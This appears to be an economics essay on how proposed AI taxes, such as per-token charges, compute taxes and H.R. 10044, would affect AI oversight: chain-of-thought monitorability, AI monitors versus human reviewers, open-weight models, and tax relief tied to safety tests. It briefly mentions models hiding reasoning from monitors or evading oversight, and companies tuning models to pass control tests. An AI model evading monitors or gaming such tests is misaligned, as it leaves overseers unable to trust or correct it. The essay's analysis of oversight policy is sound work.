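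OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost all of 24 test environments, a monitor that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and compared their abilities on math, science and coding, so the size of this tax in other kinds of work is uncertain.

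Suppose an insurer wants AI to assess a million claims and can choose between a large model and a small one. The small model writes ten times as many tokens per claim, but each token costs about a ninth as much.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning | Extra cost of the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per claim | 1,000 | 10,000 | |
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $2.20 | |
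| Total cost, no tax | $20,000 | $22,000 | $2,000 |
| With a 3% tax on the price | $20,600 | $22,660 | $2,060 |
| With a tax of 50 cents per million tokens | $20,500 | $27,000 | $6,500 |

If the insurer would pay up to $5,000 extra for easier monitoring, it chooses the small model with no tax or with the percentage tax, but switches to the large one under the fixed charge. A tax on computing power would work much like the percentage tax here if the small model costs 10% more because it uses 10% more computing.

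A fixed charge per token would also favor models that do some of their reasoning in internal calculations instead of text, a design that worries Korbak and colleagues. Researchers have explored such models. A developer that moved reasoning out of the text would owe the charge on fewer tokens. A tax on computing power wouldn't reward the change, because it applies to the calculations whether or not anyone can read them.

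Developers could also train models to reason more briefly. Faivre and Cen think even a tax on electricity might lead a developer to design models that respond in fewer tokens. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) compares a common training method, which penalizes every token equally, to a "flat tax" on computation that ignores the difference between essential steps and filler. It proposes a penalty that depends on how much information each token adds, which a tax office could hardly apply.

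But shorter reasoning may still be good enough for oversight. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models to use fewer tokens, using three methods. A monitor could usually still identify what had influenced an answer, unless training had cut the reasoning far below its original length. However, the reasoning often became less useful for predicting how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the answers became less consistent. The models were small, and the study didn't cover AI agents that carry out long tasks.

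A 3% tax is unlikely to do much harm by shortening models' reasoning, because computing costs already give developers a far stronger reason to save tokens. But a fixed charge that doubled the price of a cheap model might shorten reasoning enough to do significant harm.

### Models that nobody can recall

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can correct a dangerous flaw for all its customers at once, or withdraw the model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do either, because others run their own copies. If 500 companies run copies and 90% of them install a corrected version within a month, 50 are still running the flawed one, and the developer may not know who they are.

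A tax on hosted AI services would lead some companies to run open-weight models themselves, where the provider can't control how they are used. Faivre and Cen expect this effect to be small if the tax rate is low, because developing AI in-house is expensive for a company that only uses it as a tool. But downloading a finished model costs much less than developing one, so the effect could be larger than they suggest.

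Self-hosting also has advantages for control. A company with its own copy can read all of the model's reasoning, decide when to change versions, retrain the model and shut it down without asking a supplier. It can also keep its customers' data in-house. Open weights help outside researchers too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues could retrain their models because the weights were public. OpenAI compared its models with three from other developers that gave access to their full reasoning, and two of those, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, were open-weight.

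Whether more self-hosting makes AI easier to control depends on who needs to control it. A capable bank may supervise its own copy better than it could supervise a hosted service. But misuse is easier to stop when the model is hosted, because the provider can cut off a customer, and nobody can cut off a person who runs a downloaded copy.

H.R. 10044's clause on companies that use open-weight models to reduce workforce costs narrows the tax gap between hosted services and self-hosting. But a company that used its own copy of a model to write more advertisements with the same staff would owe nothing, while a hosted service could pass the 3% tax on to its customers. The clause also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. A self-hosted model that searched software for security holes could be far more dangerous than one that answered billing questions, but only the second might be taxed.

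Congress could close the rest of the gap by taxing self-hosted tokens at the same rate regardless of use, if the tax office could find the self-hosted copies of the models. A tax on chips or electricity would also come close to equal treatment. But equal treatment would not favor the better-supervised model.

### Software monitors and human reviewers

When one model monitors another's reasoning, a fixed charge per token would tax that reasoning twice, once when the monitored model writes it and again when the monitor reads it. OpenAI found that monitors generally improve when they reason for longer, which uses more tokens.

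Suppose the contractor that answers the phone company's emails has 100,000 replies to check. It can have an AI monitor read every reply, at 5,000 tokens per reply and $2 per million tokens, or pay someone $30 an hour to spend a minute on each of 2,000 replies.

| Tax system | Monitor checks all replies | Person checks 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's payroll tax only | $1,000 | $1,077 |
| Plus a 3% tax on AI services | $1,030 | $1,077 |
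| Plus 50 cents per million tokens | $1,250 | $1,077 |
| No payroll tax and no AI tax | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The fixed charge makes human review cheaper than the monitor, but the 3% tax doesn't. Ending the employer's payroll tax is the only one of these changes that makes any kind of oversight cheaper. It lowers the cost of human review by 7% without making the monitor more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood's tax on consumer AI would leave both columns unchanged because it exempts what businesses buy.

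A charge on replacing workers would protect human reviewers more directly. If the contractor replaced a full-time reviewer with a monitor, it would owe the same charge as if it had replaced someone who wrote replies. But it would owe the charge even if the monitor did the job better. OpenAI expects direct human supervision to become harder as AI surpasses people, and wants weaker but trusted models to help oversee stronger ones. A charge that kept people in review jobs could then preserve the less effective check. The charge would work best where people and software notice different problems, as when a monitor flags suspicious replies and a person decides what to do.

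Companies have some ways to limit the cost. OpenAI found that a model was generally easier to monitor if it was asked follow-up questions about its answer and the resulting reasoning was read too. A company could do this for only the 5% of cases that looked unusual, which would use far fewer taxable tokens than longer reasoning for every case.

### Testing and training

Developers also use tokens and computing power to test models before release. H.R. 10044 would often leave this testing untaxed, because a company would pay the larger of 2% of its tokens' value and 3% of its AI revenue. A company might sell $100 million of tokens at the market price and use another $20 million worth for safety tests. Even if the Treasury counted the tests, 2% of $120 million is $2.4 million, so the company would still pay $3 million on its revenue. The same tests would add $400,000 to the tax of a company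 that already pays on token value because it runs a large free chatbot.

A tax on training would be harder to avoid. Faivre and Cen point out that almost every company that builds a product on someone else's model has to train it further for its own purpose, and that a tax could push these companies toward using models without further training. Some of this training improves oversight. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes how to train models so that their reasoning is easier to monitor.

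Korbak and colleagues suggest that if a model becomes harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version. Suppose this means discarding the last $20 million of a $100 million training run. With a 10% tax on computing power, the developer has already paid $2 million in tax on the discarded part and can't recover it, so the tax doesn't discourage it from going back. But the tax would raise the cost of repeating that part with a better method from $20 million to $22 million.

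A tax on computing power might also slow the largest training runs, which would give outsiders more time to study each generation of models. A 10% tax would add $100 million to a $1 billion run. Some developers would make the run smaller, while others would pay the tax or move the run abroad. *Position* notes that large cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training, and regulators could use these records to follow such runs. If the tax fell only on rented computing, developers would have a reason to train in their own data centers, where no outside company keeps such records. A tax on all large clusters would make training easier to follow, because owners would have to report their clusters.

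### Tax relief for passing a test

A general tax does little to favor controllable AI, so a government could lower the rate for models that do well on safety tests. Faivre and Cen discuss lower rates for safety, fairness and privacy, and warn that companies might pass the tests without reducing the risk much.

Suppose a company with $100 million in annual AI revenue owes a 3% tax, and the government halves the tax if the company's model passes a test of how easy it is to control. Passing saves the company $1.5 million a year. If better oversight costs $1 million a year, the company will pay for it, but at $5 million it won't. If tuning the model to pass the test costs $200,000, the company will do that instead, and the government will lose $1.5 million in revenue for almost no improvement in control.

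Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, test visible reasoning by having a language model score whether a person could follow it and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A tax office could run this test itself. But Emmons and colleagues designed it to help developers track the effects of their decisions, and say it can't replace tests that challenge a model trying to evade oversight.

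OpenAI has published most of its own monitorability tests. The company promises in Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, to report results for future advanced reasoning models for as long as monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. Public tests help other developers compare their models, but a company could train on the questions, so a tax test would need secret ones. The scoring isn't settled either. Guan and colleagues found that an apparent decline on one test came from statistical noise, and they changed their scoring method to remove it. Under a tax with a pass mark, that noise could have cost a company $1.5 million.

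Korbak and colleagues say it is still unclear how much monitorability makes a model safe for a given use, so nobody knows what score would be high enough. A high score also doesn't show that anyone monitors the model after its release. It might be better to give a smaller credit for running approved tests and publishing the results, whatever they are. Companies would then have no tax reason to inflate a score, though they would still want good results for their reputation.

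### Taxing the risk of disaster

Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of AI or using it to make biological weapons, among the harms that AI companies impose on others. Developers earn the profits from more powerful models, while all of society bears the risk. A corrective tax would need a speculative estimate of that risk, so they consider taxing unusually high profits instead. That would collect money from the largest developers, but a developer with a given profit would owe the same tax whether or not it took precautions. Precautions that lowered its profit would lower its tax, but so would any other expense.

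Such a tax could do more for control by funding oversight. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. A 3% tax would raise that $10 million from about $333 million of AI sales. Faivre and Cen compare funding oversight this way with the fees that tobacco companies pay toward their own regulation. H.R. 10044 would spend all its revenue on jobs, so it wouldn't fund oversight.

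Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a tax on risk more precisely. Many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. They suggest that language models in schools might be like this if schools could no longer remove them after finding that they harmed learning. Society becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster. In simplified notation, a sector should adopt the technology when

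*G > μ · λ · η · D*

where *G* is the yearly gain from using it, *μ* is the current probability that it is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if so, *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and *D* is the loss if it couldn't. The next table uses invented values, with *μ* starting at 20%, *λ* at 10% and *η* at 50%. After ten years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to 8.4%. In the full model the gains and losses also grow over time.

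| | High-risk sector | Low-risk sector |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain, *G* | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss if it can't switch back, *D* | $2,000 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss in the first year | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss after ten years | $8.4 billion | $2.1 billion |

The low-risk sector should adopt immediately, and the high-risk sector should wait about eight years. If companies ignore the possible loss, both adopt immediately. A yearly tax equal to each sector's expected loss would correct this, but a single tax for both can't, because a tax below $10 billion stops neither sector and a tax above it stops both. Acemoglu and Lensman find more generally that taxes can produce the best pattern of adoption if they differ by sector. If that isn't feasible, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough still helps.

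They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage from a disaster would be large and would grow with the technology's abilities. Faster progress would then increase the potential damage, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

The taxes before Congress differ from the tax on risk in the example, which would start high and fall as years passed without a disaster. H.R. 10044 sets the same rates for schools, banks and power stations, and those rates would rise with unemployment.

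### Taxes compared with release rules

A tax on risk works less well if developers disagree with the government about how dangerous their products are, a problem that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also wrote the model of a robot tax that ends when today's routine workers retire.

Suppose the regulator sees a 10% chance that a new model will cause $1 billion of harm, and makes the developer pay for any harm it causes. An optimistic developer sees only a 1% chance. It expects to pay $10 million, so it releases a product that would earn $50 million, even though the regulator expects $100 million of harm. The regulator could charge ten times the harm to make up for this optimism. But a second developer that shares the regulator's view would expect to pay $1 billion, and would abandon a product worth $500 million. To charge each developer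 correctly, the regulator would have to know what each one privately believes.

A flat charge of $100 million on release would stop the first product and allow the second. But developers also decide how much to test, and the value they place on testing depends on the same private beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes based on either expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the right amount of testing and release. They recommend that the regulator either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. Financial regulators have used such trials since 2015. In April 2026 Anthropic chose a restricted release for its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about its risks.

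This approach reaches the best outcome in the paper's model even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. It still depends on the regulator's own view of the risk, so an overly cautious regulator would block useful products, just as it would set a tax too high. The regulator must also be able to withdraw the product after the trial, which is possible with a hosted model but not with published weights. Any trial of a model with published weights would therefore have to take place before publication.

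Other economists are more favorable to payments. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making companies liable for harm after it occurs works better than restricting them in advance in many scenarios. This finding is less convincing for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, society expects to lose $10 billion, but the company's owners expect to lose only $100 million. Faivre and Cen also think a price is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm, since a company may treat the tax as permission to continue.
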